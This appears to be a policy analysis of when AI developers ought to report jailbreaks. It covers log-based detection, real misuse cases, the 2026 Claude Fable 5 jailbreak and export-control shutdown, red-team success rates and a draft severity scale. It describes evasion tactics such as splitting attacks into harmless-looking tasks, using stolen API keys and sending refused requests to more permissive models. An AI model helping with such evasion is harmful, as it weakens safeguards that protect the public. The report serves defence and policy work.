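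Thirty days of records can miss most of a method's misuse. If criminals had used a method steadily for 90 days before a researcher reported it, the search would cover only the last third of that use. A developer that waits five days before searching also loses five more days of evidence, unless it stops deleting records as soon as it hears of the method.

Some customers' conversations aren't stored, so they can't provide reliable evidence under an exploitation trigger. The chikungunya platform, for example, sent its traffic through a zero-data-retention service, and its users kept reaching Claude that way after the bans. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite legal scholars who warned in 2024 that developers may avoid documenting their models' risks because a written record could help plaintiffs prove negligence. An exploitation trigger would add to that incentive unless the law also required developers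 to keep and search their logs.

The name on an account may not belong to the person using it. In the spring of 2026, a French-speaking hacktivist ran a month-long campaign against European political parties and media entirely on stolen API keys, using a tool that mixed his traffic with that of the keys' owners. Anthropic also investigated an account belonging to a reseller with more than a dozen unrelated customers, who together exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude in a few days. DW reports that researchers have seen extremists on Telegram trade prompts and split the cost of ChatGPT subscriptions. A developer that finds five accounts in its logs could therefore be dealing with fewer than five people or many more.

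### What logs miss

The strongest objection to relying on logs is that a successful jailbreak is one the safeguards missed. A classifier that misses a dangerous request when it arrives may well miss it again in the logs. This is less of a problem when a developer has several kinds of safeguard. The espionage group got past Claude's training by dividing its attacks into small technical tasks that each looked legitimate. But at its busiest the group was sending thousands of requests, several operations a second, and this sustained activity eventually led to its detection.

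People who only want advice don't need to use a model much. In one of Anthropic's biology cases, a reseller's customer drafted a whole grant application on the relatives of the smallpox virus in about an hour. Someone who needed only a few answers about a weapon would leave even less evidence. Monitoring therefore works best against cyberattacks that run through the model, and much less well against people who only ask it for advice.

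Dangerous requests can also look harmless when read one at a time. A buyer in Moscow used Claude to evade European export controls, but Anthropic says each of his requests, for quotes, tender documents or lists of suppliers, seemed mundane. The Yemeni group spread its work over many sessions so that no single session revealed its purpose. These tactics make it much harder to detect the use of jailbreaks that nobody has reported. They matter less once the developer knows a jailbreak, because it can look for the method whatever the subject of the request.

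Developers of open-weight models usually have no logs to search, because the models run on other people's computers. In 2024, NTIA, the American telecommunications agency, listed the ability to use AI without sharing data with third parties as a benefit of open models, but the same privacy hides misuse from the developer. WBUR's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026) reports that removing an open model's safeguards once took time and deep expertise but has recently become much easier and more popular. Vicens reported for Reuters in January 2026 (*Open-source AI models vulnerable to criminal misuse, researchers warn*) that researchers had found thousands of servers running open models outside the major platforms' controls, with safeguards removed in hundreds of cases.

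Outsiders can therefore see some of this use, but not most of it. Jailbreaking a model on one's own computer also doesn't meet the Act's definition, so a reporting duty triggered by exploitation would almost never begin for an open model. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), which favours openness where developers can manage the risks, warns that even well-intentioned openness can undermine safety if nobody can monitor and respond to misuse.

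Many people also use more than one model, so one company's logs may hold only the harmless part of a project. In another of Anthropic's cases, a Chinese developer of software for attacking air defences ran a model on his own network alongside Claude. The operator of the chikungunya platform built a mechanism that sent requests Claude would refuse to a competitor's more permissive model. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) also reports that malicious users in the cases the company has investigated may turn to different models at different stages of their work.

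These weaknesses can do the most harm in biology, where the first sign that someone has exploited a jailbreak may be an outbreak that doesn't look like an attack. Anthropic points out that chikungunya circulates naturally, so a deliberate release would be hard to distinguish from an ordinary epidemic. Investigators who suspected an attack would then have to connect it to a conversation from months earlier, after a record kept for only 30 days had been deleted.

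### How the known cases came to light

The public record of malicious use has grown quickly since late 2025. The table lists five cases in which users bypassed safeguards or access controls.

| Case | Who noticed, and how | How long it had gone on |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese state-sponsored espionage against about 30 organisations | Anthropic, from sustained activity, in mid-September 2025 | Anthropic gives no start date, but long enough to breach a handful of targets |
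| A Russian-speaking criminal with a jailbroken Gemini | Trend Micro, a security company, from 200 of his session logs | He began using AI in September 2025, and the logs run to 21 April 2026 |
| Boko Haram and its rival faction, ISWAP | A Cambridge researcher, from interviews with former members | About three years between the start of ISIS's training in 2023 and the study's publication in July 2026 |
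| The missile group in Yemen | Anthropic, in an internal investigation | At least until the group had test-fired a rocket |
| Research on adapting bird flu to mammals | Anthropic, in May 2026 | Several weeks and thousands of messages |

The espionage campaign is the strongest example in favour of relying on developers. After Anthropic noticed the activity, it spent ten days mapping the operation, banned accounts as it identified them, and told affected organisations and the authorities. It published its account in November. Under the Act's test, the duty to report would have begun during those ten days, when suspicion became reasonable certainty. Anthropic doesn't say whether it knew of the weakness before the group used it, or for how long, so we can't calculate how much earlier a duty triggered by discovery would have led to a report.

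In the Russian case, an outside company, Trend Micro, assembled the evidence. Trend Micro's *One Man, One AI, One Fake Persona* describes a man known as "bandcampro" who had run a Telegram channel for American conspiracy theorists for five years and turned to AI to automate its content, fraud and password theft. The company analysed his Gemini sessions from 19 March to 21 April 2026. According to Help Net Security's *Russian cybercriminal used jailbroken Gemini CLI to rebuild botnet infrastructure* (2026), he controlled eight computers in a dental clinic and gained access to its patient database. This evidence would satisfy almost any reading of the Act's definition, since it includes the jailbroken sessions, a criminal user and a victim. But Google could be certain of the exploitation only after seeing Trend Micro's records or finding the sessions in its own.

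Criminals' carelessness led to several other discoveries. Gambit Security found the attacks that used Cursor because a server linked to a ransomware group was open to the internet. Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026) reports that Cisco's Talos group studied prompt histories that hackers had accidentally exposed online, from tools including Claude Code and Gemini. OpenAI (2025) connected some accounts to Russian-speaking criminals because they posted evidence of their activities in a Telegram channel. Tips also help. OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) credits a lead from WhatsApp with starting its investigation of a Cambodian fraud network, and Anthropic found a Russian propaganda operation in the Central African Republic after a tip from campaigners at All Eyes on Wagner. These last two cases involved misuse that may not have needed a jailbreak.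 Together, the discoveries suggest that careful users, who don't expose their servers or post about their activities, are under-represented among the known cases.

The Decoder's *Terrorist groups are using every major AI chatbot for attack planning* reports that Antonia Juelich, a Cambridge researcher, conducted 57 interviews with 27 former Boko Haram members. It lists ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok, Meta AI and DeepSeek among the tools the group used. The Washington Examiner's *How Boko Haram adopted artificial intelligence* (2026) dates the interviews to 2025 and 2026. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, reports that Islamic State West Africa Province (ISWAP) received encrypted laptops, paid subscriptions and advice on bypassing restrictions over several years, and that factions set up AI teams of five to 20 people.

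Juelich's interviews leave little doubt that the users had malicious intent, and ADF Magazine quotes her conclusion that they "successfully circumvented some safeguards". But interviews with former group members don't include the prompts, accounts or dates a developer would need, and memories may be inaccurate. One former member described asking how to build a bomb and getting an answer, so he may not have needed a jailbreak. Each of the companies The Decoder names would have good reason to investigate, but none could identify which flaw to report from the interviews alone. Logs kept for only 30 days would have held nothing from the years the study describes by the time it was published.

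The bird flu case has the opposite weakness. Anthropic has thousands of the researcher's messages and knows which models he used, but it doesn't claim that he meant harm. An exploitation trigger requires both the flaw and the malice to be clear, as they were in the espionage campaign and the "bandcampro" case but not in either of these two. HSToday's *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks* quotes Juelich's advice to test safeguards against "trained groups that share methods, switch accounts and keep coming back". Jailbreak use by such groups is also the hardest to trace to a particular person.

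### One method and 30 days of logs

Suppose the developer confirms the researcher's universal jailbreak on day 0 and keeps every conversation for 30 days. It blocks the reported text on day 1 and starts searching its logs on day 2, when the oldest remaining record is from day −28.

Searching for the jailbreak's exact text would miss people who reworded it, so the engineers use a classifier that looks for similar prompts. If the logs hold a billion conversations and the classifier wrongly flags one in 100,000, reviewers have to read 10,000 harmless conversations. At three minutes each, that takes 500 hours, or just over three working days for 20 people. On day 5, they have five accounts left besides the researcher's own.

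| Account | What the logs contain | Is this malicious exploitation? |
|---|---|---|
| A | Offensive jokes, which the user later posted on a forum | Probably not |
| B | Questions on many forbidden subjects, from a user who claims to be a safety researcher | Possibly, since criminals make the same claim |
| C | Detailed help with attacking a named hospital, obtained with a stolen API key | Yes, with reasonable certainty |
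| D | Eleven expert questions about a dangerous pathogen on day −27, through a reseller, and nothing since | Impossible to tell from the logs |
| E | One test question | Probably not |

If discovery triggered the Act's deadlines, the 24 hours would have started on day 0 and the early warning would have been due on day 1. If exploitation triggered them, the start would depend on account C. A reviewer who reads that account's conversation on day 5 sees a stolen key, a named target and the model's answers. That should be enough for reasonable certainty, so the warning would be due on day 6.

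The better reading is that the 24 hours start without waiting for the hospital to confirm the attack. The duty concerns the jailbreak, and somebody had already exploited it when the model gave the help, whether or not the attack succeeded. The developer might reply that it must first hear from the hospital, because models sometimes report successes that never happened. On that view, if the hospital took a week to check its systems, the 24 hours would start on day 12.

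Without account C, the authority might never receive a report. The developer would seriously suspect only account D and would have few ways to settle whether it was exploiting the flaw. The questions might have come from a vaccine laboratory, and the reseller might not answer or might not know its own customers. The Commission's test requires reasonable certainty of exploitation, and the developer could honestly say that it had none. The developer can see account D's questions only because it began searching promptly. If the engineers had waited until day 4, the oldest record would have been from day −26, and those containing the questions about the pathogen would already have been gone.

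A legislator could lower the standard for the most dangerous subjects, so that the duty starts when the logs contain a dangerous answer and the developer can't establish that the user was entitled to it. Accounts B and D might then both trigger the duty. That wouldn't add many reports, because the developer reports the jailbreak once, however many accounts used it. But some innocent researchers would trigger the duty, and a jailbreak that had circulated for a few weeks would often leave at least one match that nobody could explain. In this example, the duty would start on day 5, five days later than under a discovery trigger, and only if the developer had kept its logs and searched them in time.

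## What happened when the US government learned of a jailbreak in Claude Fable 5?

In June 2026, American officials had to judge a jailbreak without any evidence like the conversation in account C. Researchers had bypassed the safeguards of Claude Fable 5, Anthropic's newest public model, within two days of its release. No law required anyone to report the finding, but it reached senior officials almost at once. About a day later, the Commerce Department issued an order that led Anthropic to take the model offline worldwide. According to CNAS, this was the first time the government had used export control powers to restrict an AI model.

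### The executive order of 2 June

A week before the release, President Trump had signed an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), that gave the Treasury Secretary 30 days to form an "AI cybersecurity clearinghouse" with the National Security Agency, CISA and the National Cyber Director. AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure can choose to join. The clearinghouse is meant to coordinate scanning for software vulnerabilities, confirm the ones it finds, decide which to repair first and help distribute the patches.

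The order doesn't mention jailbreaks. The clearinghouse's remit clearly covers a flaw that an AI model finds in a bank's software, but it doesn't clearly cover a way around the model's own safeguards. Even if the clearinghouse had existed at the time of the Fable case, it would have had very little to do, because the software flaws in the researchers' report were either already public or planted for the test.

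The order also gave agencies 60 days to design a voluntary framework for the most capable models. The NSA's director would decide which models counted as "covered frontier models", and developers could give the government access to them for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. The same section states that it does not authorise any mandatory licence or permit for releasing an AI model. On 12 June, ten days after the signing, neither deadline had arrived.

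### From release to shutdown

On Tuesday 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public with strong safeguards. The same day, it released Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, to a small number of partners in Project Glasswing, its defensive cybersecurity programme. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) cites a source close to the company who said Anthropic had notified the government of the release date several times and nobody had objected. Newswav's *The Full Story Behind the Fable 5 Suspension*, a much weaker source, reports that officials asked for a delay and Anthropic refused.

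On Thursday evening, Amazon called administration officials to share a report by its researchers, who had got past Fable 5's safeguards. At least five other companies also called officials that evening or on Friday morning. Some people speculated about Amazon's motives because it is a major investor in Anthropic and sells access to its models. According to ITPro's *Anthropic suspends Fable and Mythos systems*, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, reportedly discussed the issue with US officials, and he was concerned about the abilities of frontier models in general rather than Anthropic in particular. Amazon would say only that governments often seek its advice on security risks.

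It is also unclear whether Amazon told Anthropic before it told the government, as is usual in coordinated disclosure. ITPro reports that Amazon shared its findings with Anthropic first, while Newswav, relying on the Wall Street Journal, reports that it went to the Commerce Department instead. Neither gives a date for any contact with Anthropic, so it isn't possible to tell how long the company had to respond before officials stepped in.

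On Friday 12 June, officials spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at the company told Axios that the government called at 1 p.m. and gave it 90 minutes to take down both models because of a "national security threat", without giving further details. Anthropic kept them online. At 5:21 p.m. it received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, quoted in News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Under its terms, Anthropic needed a licence to export or transfer either model to any other country or to any "foreign person", including its own foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so by about 10 p.m. it had cut off access for everyone.

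### Whether anyone had misused the jailbreak

No one has publicly alleged that a malicious actor used the method in Amazon's report. Lutnick's letter cited a future risk. Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) reports that officials worried that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could use the models. On the day of the order, Anthropic said that nobody had shown it a concerning jailbreak of Fable 5 that had led to a harmful result.

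The Washington Examiner's *US releases Anthropic's Mythos model to companies and agencies after block* attributes the restrictions to concerns that a group linked to China had accessed Mythos. None of the other accounts cited here repeats this claim. Even if the claim is accurate, it isn't evidence that anyone exploited the flaw in Fable 5, because Mythos is a different model and had fewer safeguards to get past.

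Under the Cyber Resilience Act's definition, Anthropic would have had nothing to report, because the only people known to have used the method were researchers, and the Act excludes their good-faith findings. A duty triggered by discovery would have started once Anthropic had confirmed Amazon's result, and officials would have received Anthropic's account of the flaw as well as Amazon's.

### How serious the jailbreak was

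Anthropic described the method as a "narrow, non-universal jailbreak". In its first statement, written the same evening, the company said the method had revealed a small number of minor, previously known software flaws, which other public models could find without any bypass. In Anthropic's later tests, less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, found the same flaws, and all eight models tested could match the one exploit demonstration in Amazon's report. Anthropic concluded that the method had reached only the safety margin.

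Officials emphasised that the report came from a "highly credible trusted partner" and stressed what the underlying model could do. An administration official told Axios that they did not see other companies' models as national security threats because none surpassed the bar set by Mythos. That would explain why officials had left GPT-5.5 online, although UK AISI had found a universal jailbreak for it in April. Anthropic says that Mythos 5 finds and exploits software flaws better than any other model and all but the most skilled human experts. In the officials' view, Fable 5's safeguards were the main thing keeping those skills from the public, so even a small gap mattered.

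The two sides could therefore agree on what Amazon's researchers had obtained and still disagree about the danger. Anthropic's comparison with weaker models is good evidence about the reported method, but much poorer evidence of what a determined attacker might have achieved by developing it further. UK AISI's work before the release also suggests that Fable 5's defences could be beaten with effort. According to CNAS, the institute built a jailbreak for single exchanges within hours and extended it within days to longer tasks that the model carries out by itself. Anthropic maintains that no tester found a universal jailbreak, which is compatible with CNAS's account if the institute's method unlocked only some kinds of help.

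The most detailed outside opinion came from Katie Moussouris, who had signed the 2023 letter against the EU's reporting duty. Anthropic gave her Amazon's report. She told Axios that the government's response "seems way out of line with what's actually in the research report", because the model had given the kind of help that defenders need. *The Once And Future Fable #3*, a June post by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, quotes her longer account. In it, she says the researchers used open-source code with published flaws and new code in which they had planted others. Fable 5 refused their first request, and turning its later answers into working test scripts took several manual steps.

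Moussouris is an authority on disclosure and was apparently the only outside expert who had read the report, but Anthropic chose her, and she judged the document without testing the model. Her account also contradicts Mowshowitz's claim that there was no jailbreak. The model refused and the researchers got past the refusal, so a safeguard failed, even if it was meant to block something fairly harmless.

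CAISI, the Commerce Department's centre for testing AI models, examined the safeguards before and after Anthropic changed them. Anthropic reports that CAISI's researchers agreed that both versions were "extraordinarily strong". If so, the government's technical specialists held a much better opinion of the original safeguards than the order implied. However, their assessment is public only through Anthropic's account, and it concerns the safeguards as a whole, which could be strong and still have one serious gap.

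### The new classifier and the return of access

Anthropic representatives spent the next two weeks meeting with officials about specific security issues. On 26 June, Lutnick allowed a list of approved organisations to use Mythos 5 again. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) notes that the restrictions on Fable 5 stayed in place and that it wasn't clear how Anthropic had addressed the government's concerns. The model with fewer safeguards therefore came back first, which makes sense if the government was mainly worried about who could use the models, since it could choose the users of Mythos 5 but not those of Fable 5, a public product. Lutnick withdrew the remaining controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 worldwide on 1 July.

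By then Anthropic had trained the classifier that it says blocks the reported method in over 99% of cases. In the rest, it says, the model may give some information, but not in enough detail to help an attacker. When the classifier blocks a request, Fable 5 notifies the user and passes the request to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8.

Opus 4.8 was one of the weaker models that had found the same flaws in Anthropic's tests. If Anthropic is right that the method gave access to nothing more, the classifier does very little to limit an attacker, who may get a similar answer from the older model. The classifier is much more valuable if officials were right to fear that the method could be extended, because it would then block access to skills that Opus 4.8 doesn't have.

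The extra caution mainly affects people doing routine coding and debugging, and Anthropic hasn't said how many more of their harmless requests the classifier flags. If programmers sent ten million such requests a day and the classifier wrongly flagged one more in every 200, it would divert 50,000 harmless requests a day to the weaker model. In thezvi's *Fable #6*, Mowshowitz quotes Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, who expects the change to make American models much less useful for defence outside a trusted group of users. Stamos says that even companies in that group can't build products on the restricted models, so he predicts that security start-ups will turn to Chinese ones. No figures on such a shift are available yet, but it is plausible because Kimi K2.7, a Chinese model, had matched Fable 5 on the reported tasks.

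### What Anthropic promised, and whether Commerce made it a condition

When the controls ended, Anthropic published four commitments. It will give government evaluators earlier access to its most advanced models and their safeguards, with technical staff to help them. It will put dedicated teams and computing power into joint research, and it will work with the government and other developers on a voluntary security standard.

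Under the remaining commitment, Anthropic will "quickly investigate, triage, and notify" the appropriate officials when it identifies significant jailbreaks or patterns of misuse. It will also let them test the safeguards it builds in response, send them its reports on misuse before publication and take part in the clearinghouse. The commitment is voluntary and takes effect on discovery, but only for significant flaws. It sets no deadline and names no office, and Anthropic decides what is significant. The company is drafting a severity scale with Amazon, Microsoft and Google, which might eventually make that decision less Anthropic's alone.

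The government described the deal somewhat differently. Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, reports that Commerce lifted the restrictions after Anthropic made three commitments. *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*, a Reuters story in The Straits Times, quotes them from Lutnick's letter. Anthropic agreed to proactively detect and address security risks, to work with the government on protocols and standards for current and future models, and "to inform the US government of any malicious activity".

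The law firm Spencer Fane's analysis, *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), quotes the letter's final paragraph, in which the department reserves the right to reconsider a licence requirement if circumstances change "or should Anthropic fail to adhere to its commitments". The report that Commerce attached conditions is therefore accurate in substance. Anthropic's post lists the commitments but doesn't mention that the controls could return if it broke them. Spencer Fane points out that the letter gives no criteria for reimposing the controls and no right to notice, a hearing or an appeal.

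The two versions of the reporting promise take effect at different points. Promising to report "any malicious activity" is like promising to report every exploitation of a flaw, however minor, while Anthropic's wording also covers flaws that nobody has misused. The table applies both versions to four situations, assuming that each phrase has its ordinary meaning.

| Situation | "Any malicious activity" (Lutnick's letter) | "Significant jailbreaks or misuse patterns" (Anthropic's post) |
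|---|---|---|
| A researcher finds a universal jailbreak and nobody misuses it | No notice | Notice |
| Amazon's finding, as Anthropic rates it | No notice | Probably no notice, because Anthropic considers it minor |
| A criminal uses a minor jailbreak once | Notice | Probably no notice |
| A criminal group misuses the model for months without a jailbreak | Notice | Notice |

Neither promise clearly covers the finding that started the episode. Read literally, the letter would also lead to many minor reports, since Anthropic was banning about 16 accounts a week for cyber misuse alone in the year to March 2026. The two sides have presumably agreed on something more workable in private, but they have not disclosed the detailed terms. In a September interview, Axios' *Lutnick* (2026), the Commerce Secretary said of Anthropic, "They've done what we asked."

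### Overreaction or justified precaution

The main argument that the government overreacted is that the jailbreak revealed little. Every developer's safeguards are open to narrow jailbreaks, and Anthropic argued that a rule of withdrawing a model over one such jailbreak would stop almost all new releases. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter to Lutnick and the National Cyber Director within two days of the order. According to Spencer Fane's summary, they thought the threat was overstated. The shutdown also took Mythos 5 away from organisations that were using it to defend their systems. Some European lawmakers called Washington's power to cut off access a "kill switch".

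Export control was also a poor tool for this problem. A jailbreak works equally well for American criminals, who aren't covered by a rule about foreign nationals. The order stopped domestic misuse only because Anthropic couldn't tell which of its users were foreign nationals. The legal basis was uncertain too. Experts quoted by the Miami Herald pointed out that companies usually give remote access to AI models rather than exporting them, and that export rules don't control remote access. In the Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026), a bipartisan group of House members asked the department on 18 June to identify its legal authority and to say whether it had followed the interagency and public notice process that applies when the government places an emerging technology under export control.

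The argument for precaution starts from what officials knew on the Friday. A company that knew the model well had reported a failure in its safeguards, and several other companies had called about it. According to CNAS, officials had heard that researchers at several companies had jailbroken the model. Only Amazon's findings have been discussed publicly in any detail, so outsiders can't tell whether the others found the same weakness or something worse. Anthropic had told officials that the method was simple and worked on other models, but they had only its word for this, and it was refusing to pause. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the order would never have happened if Anthropic had moved to fix the problem or suspend access. Anthropic could restore the model if officials were wrong to act, but nobody could undo a successful attack on a power grid.

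Mowshowitz thought the technical claim absurd but accepted part of this argument. He wrote that the White House needs to be able to demand that a company take such a model offline and deserves some deference in an emergency, and that Anthropic should have taken Fable 5 down.

Precaution is a good argument for a pause of a day or two, but a much weaker one for 18 days. The central disagreement was whether weaker models could do the same thing, and a few specialists, such as those at the Commerce Department's CAISI, could have checked that quickly by giving those models the tasks in Amazon's report. Officials had learned of the flaw about as early as any reporting duty could have arranged. But they had no agreed level of severity at which to act and no standing process for sending the flaw to people who could reproduce it. CNAS has since proposed such a process. Testing the weaker models would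 not have shown how much further a skilled attacker could take the method. Finding that out would have taken days of trying to extend it, and officials would still have had to decide whether to keep Fable 5 online in the meantime.

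## How many flaws would a discovery trigger catch, and can a severity rating narrow them?

In June 2026, American officials had to decide how much one jailbreak mattered. Under a discovery trigger, an authority would have to make the same decision every time a developer confirmed a jailbreak, so its workload would depend on how often people who look for jailbreaks find them. The rates in published tests vary widely, partly because testers count different things as success.

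### How often testers get through

The best published result for defenders is still Anthropic's from January 2026, in which more than 1,700 hours of red-teaming produced no universal jailbreak. CNAS puts the number of attempts at 198,000, or about 116 an hour, so the testers probably automated much of the work.

A result of zero doesn't prove that no universal jailbreak existed. By the rule of three, a rough statistical guide, if n independent tries all fail, the true success rate is below about 3/n, with 95% confidence. If each of the 1,700 hours counts as one try, the upper limit is one universal jailbreak per 567 hours. At that rate, 10,000 people who each spent an hour on the model would find about 18. Real testers learn from their failures, so their tries aren't independent, and most members of the public are less skilled. But a model with millions of users will face far more than 1,700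 hours of attempts.

CNAS links UK AISI's six-hour success against GPT-5.5 to a stronger attack method that AISI developed in February, after Anthropic's test. The attackers, models and methods all differed, so the two results don't show that Anthropic's defence was hundreds of times stronger than OpenAI's.

UK AISI's jailbreak for Fable 5 seems to contradict Anthropic's statement that nobody had found a universal one. According to the institute's account in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the method got answers to single questions about offensive hacking. In longer tasks, it sometimes got the model through several malicious steps, but the testers couldn't reliably get it to finish a task. They were still trying when Anthropic released the model.

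Both accounts can be true because of how Anthropic defines its terms. The system card defines a universal jailbreak as one that unblocks most or all cyber tasks at once, and a task-specific jailbreak as one that lets the model complete a particular task. UK AISI's jailbreak fits neither definition well, since it unlocked answers to many questions but couldn't reliably unlock the long tasks that Anthropic mainly trained its classifiers to stop. It might well count as universal under CNAS's broader definition.

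UK AISI called its findings interim. It also warned against using the time its testers needed to compare Fable 5 with other models, because they had to adapt their methods to a new kind of test. Anthropic expected its classifiers to hold for only several days against continuous attack by top experts. Under a discovery trigger, the company would have had to decide on release day whether UK AISI's unfinished jailbreak was a reportable flaw.

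FAR.AI's July 2026 comparison avoids some of these problems because the testers ran the same attacks on four models under the same conditions. According to its press release, *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), they combined more than 60 publicly documented techniques into 1,000 random attacks and 500 expert-guided attacks. They tested each model in five areas of risk, including biological weapons and cyberattacks. An attack counted as a universal jailbreak if it succeeded on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in an area.

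| Model | Found by random attacks | Found by expert-guided attacks | Total | Estimated cost of finding one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | 448 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | 249 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Over $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | 0 | Over $14,200 |

Assuming FAR.AI counted each attack once, 77% of the expert-guided attacks on Grok 4.5 were universal jailbreaks, compared with about 6% of the random ones. The cost estimates in FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) assume an attacker who uses FAR.AI's tools but makes little effort, so they are too low for a beginner without those tools and too high for an expert.

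The zeros apply only to the attacks that FAR.AI ran, and it held some back. UK AISI had already found universal jailbreaks for GPT-5.6 Sol. Barton-Cooper and Gleave acknowledge that one of them got the model to help with cyberattacks, even though Gleave is FAR.AI's chief executive and has reason to defend its results. The comparison is good evidence that some developers defend much better than others against known techniques, but it can't show how many jailbreaks a determined expert would find in the two strongest models.

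The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, ran a test that was closer to ordinary misuse. In the spring of 2026, its investigators asked Claude, Gemini, Grok and ChatGPT for help planning attacks, without telling the developers. MeriTalk (2026), a news site on government technology, reports that GAO randomly assigned two chatbots to a scenario with an explosive device and two to an attack on the electricity grid. All four showed some resistance, such as refusing requests, but the investigators got usable information from each in under 12 hours. They combined it with outside sources and their own experience to make plans that GAO judged largely viable. GAO published the results on 18 November but did not release its prompts or say which chatbot had produced which plan.

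GAO ran only one test per chatbot, according to FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* (2026), and accepted Anthropic's point that this was too few for statistical significance or for comparing the companies. IBTimes UK's *US Watchdog Got Four Popular AI Chatbots To Help Plan Terror Attacks* (2026) describes other objections. Anthropic questioned whether the chatbots had given the investigators any advantage over an ordinary internet search, and GAO acknowledged that a controlled comparison would have been useful. OpenAI complained that the report didn't consistently separate ChatGPT's contributions from the investigators' own. It also used its newer GPT-6 Astra to rerun the requests behind 325 responses and reported more refusals, but no outsider has verified that result.

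The models were also older or weaker than those in FAR.AI's comparison. Homeland Security News Wire's *A Weak First Lock* (2026) lists them as Claude 4, Grok 4, the GPT-5 series and Gemini 3 Flash. GAO's work therefore shows that a few skilled people could get past that spring's consumer safeguards in a day or two. It doesn't show that they had a reusable method, or that Fable 5's stronger safeguards would have failed too.

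A developer can also host a jailbreak without recognising it. In the tests, one company suspended an investigator's account only after the testing had ended. Two others removed parts of the chat histories, but GAO couldn't tell whether they had done so for safety or by mistake. Under a discovery trigger, a company that hadn't noticed the jailbreak would have had no duty to report it until the investigators came forward.

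### Why a duty to report every jailbreak wouldn't work

FAR.AI found 697 universal jailbreaks in two models in one series of tests, compared with the 884 newly exploited software flaws that VulnCheck counted in all of 2025. If each jailbreak took one working day to assess, the 697 would occupy three or four people for a year. That work would come from one non-profit's tests alone, and developers test their own models continually.

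Combining techniques can also produce a very large number of variants. Sixty techniques make 34,220 different combinations of three. If those combinations worked on Grok 4.5 as often as FAR.AI's random attacks did, about 2,200 of them would be universal jailbreaks. The real number could be much higher or lower, but anyone with suitable tools could generate more reports than an authority could read.

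Narrow jailbreaks would add many more. The security company Gray Swan runs a competition with Anthropic that rewards people for getting past Anthropic's safeguards. By 5 June 2026, participants had made about 100,000 attempts in the public part, which used Claude Opus 4.8 with safeguards similar to Fable 5's. Even if only one attempt in 1,000 had got forbidden output, that would have meant 100 discoveries.

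An authority would learn very little from most of these reports. FAR.AI says every weakness it found belongs to a known class of attack for which defences exist. One report that Grok 4.5 was vulnerable to a particular class would be nearly as useful as hundreds of reports on individual variants. A report showing only that a model can be jailbroken would also add little, because MLCommons, an industry group that designs AI benchmarks, tested 39 models and found none as safe under jailbreak attempts as in normal use.

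Safeguards also fail when nobody is trying to get past them. On ExploitBench, a test of skill at exploiting software flaws, Anthropic's cyber safeguards for Fable 5 flagged 407 of 410 runs, after 27 turns on average, and missed three even though the test did not disguise its requests. A law covering every safeguard failure would make each such miss reportable, including those in the developer's routine testing.

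Some claims to have found a flaw turn out to be partly or wholly wrong. SecurityWeek describes a researcher's claim to have jailbroken Fable 5. Anthropic examined the examples and concluded that Fable 5 hadn't produced some of the outputs, and that the rest contained only general information from public sources. Anthropic may be right, but it was judging its own safeguards, and no one else has published an assessment.

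A discovery trigger therefore needs a filter like CVSS, which rates the severity of software flaws. Resilient Cyber argues that security problems that will never be fully solved need a standard measure of severity, so that organisations can decide what to deal with first. The software industry took two decades to learn this, according to the essay, and AI companies began drafting their own measures only in 2026.

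### Anthropic's draft scale

After restoring Fable 5, Anthropic published an early draft of a Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale that it had been working on with its Glasswing partners. The scale runs from CJS-0 (informational) through low, medium and high to CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. If "several" meant three, a CJS-4 jailbreak would be 27 times as serious as a CJS-1.

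The level depends on scores for four qualities, which Anthropic calls axes.

| Axis | What it measures | What gets a high score | What gets a low score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far the jailbreak takes attackers beyond the tools they already have | Work at an expert's level, or a large saving of experts' time, with severe consequences if misused | Nothing that existing tools can't already provide |
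| Breadth | How many offensive tasks the same technique works on | Many targets and types of attack | A single software vulnerability |
| Ease of weaponization | How much work remains for someone who already knows the technique | The model does most of the work and the user needs little skill with language models | The user needs a lot of skill and effort |
| Discoverability | How easily an attacker could obtain the technique | It is public, or so easy to find that it might as well be | It takes months of specialist work, or a trusted finder is keeping it secret |

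Capability gain and ease of weaponization concern different kinds of skill. A jailbreak that helps even professional hackers but requires an expert in language models to make it work would score high on capability gain and low on ease. Unreliable output lowers the capability gain, because the model replaces less of the attacker's own skill if the attacker needs expertise to pick out the right answers.

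The assessor adds the four scores and looks up the total in a table to get a provisional level. If capability gain is zero, however, the jailbreak is CJS-0, regardless of its breadth or ease of use.

The assessor may raise the provisional level but may not lower it. Anthropic's possible reasons for raising it include the lack of a near-term remedy and other unfixed weaknesses that combine with this one to make both worse. A single dangerous result may also be enough, such as a narrow, unreliable jailbreak leading the model to a hard-to-find critical flaw in widely used software.

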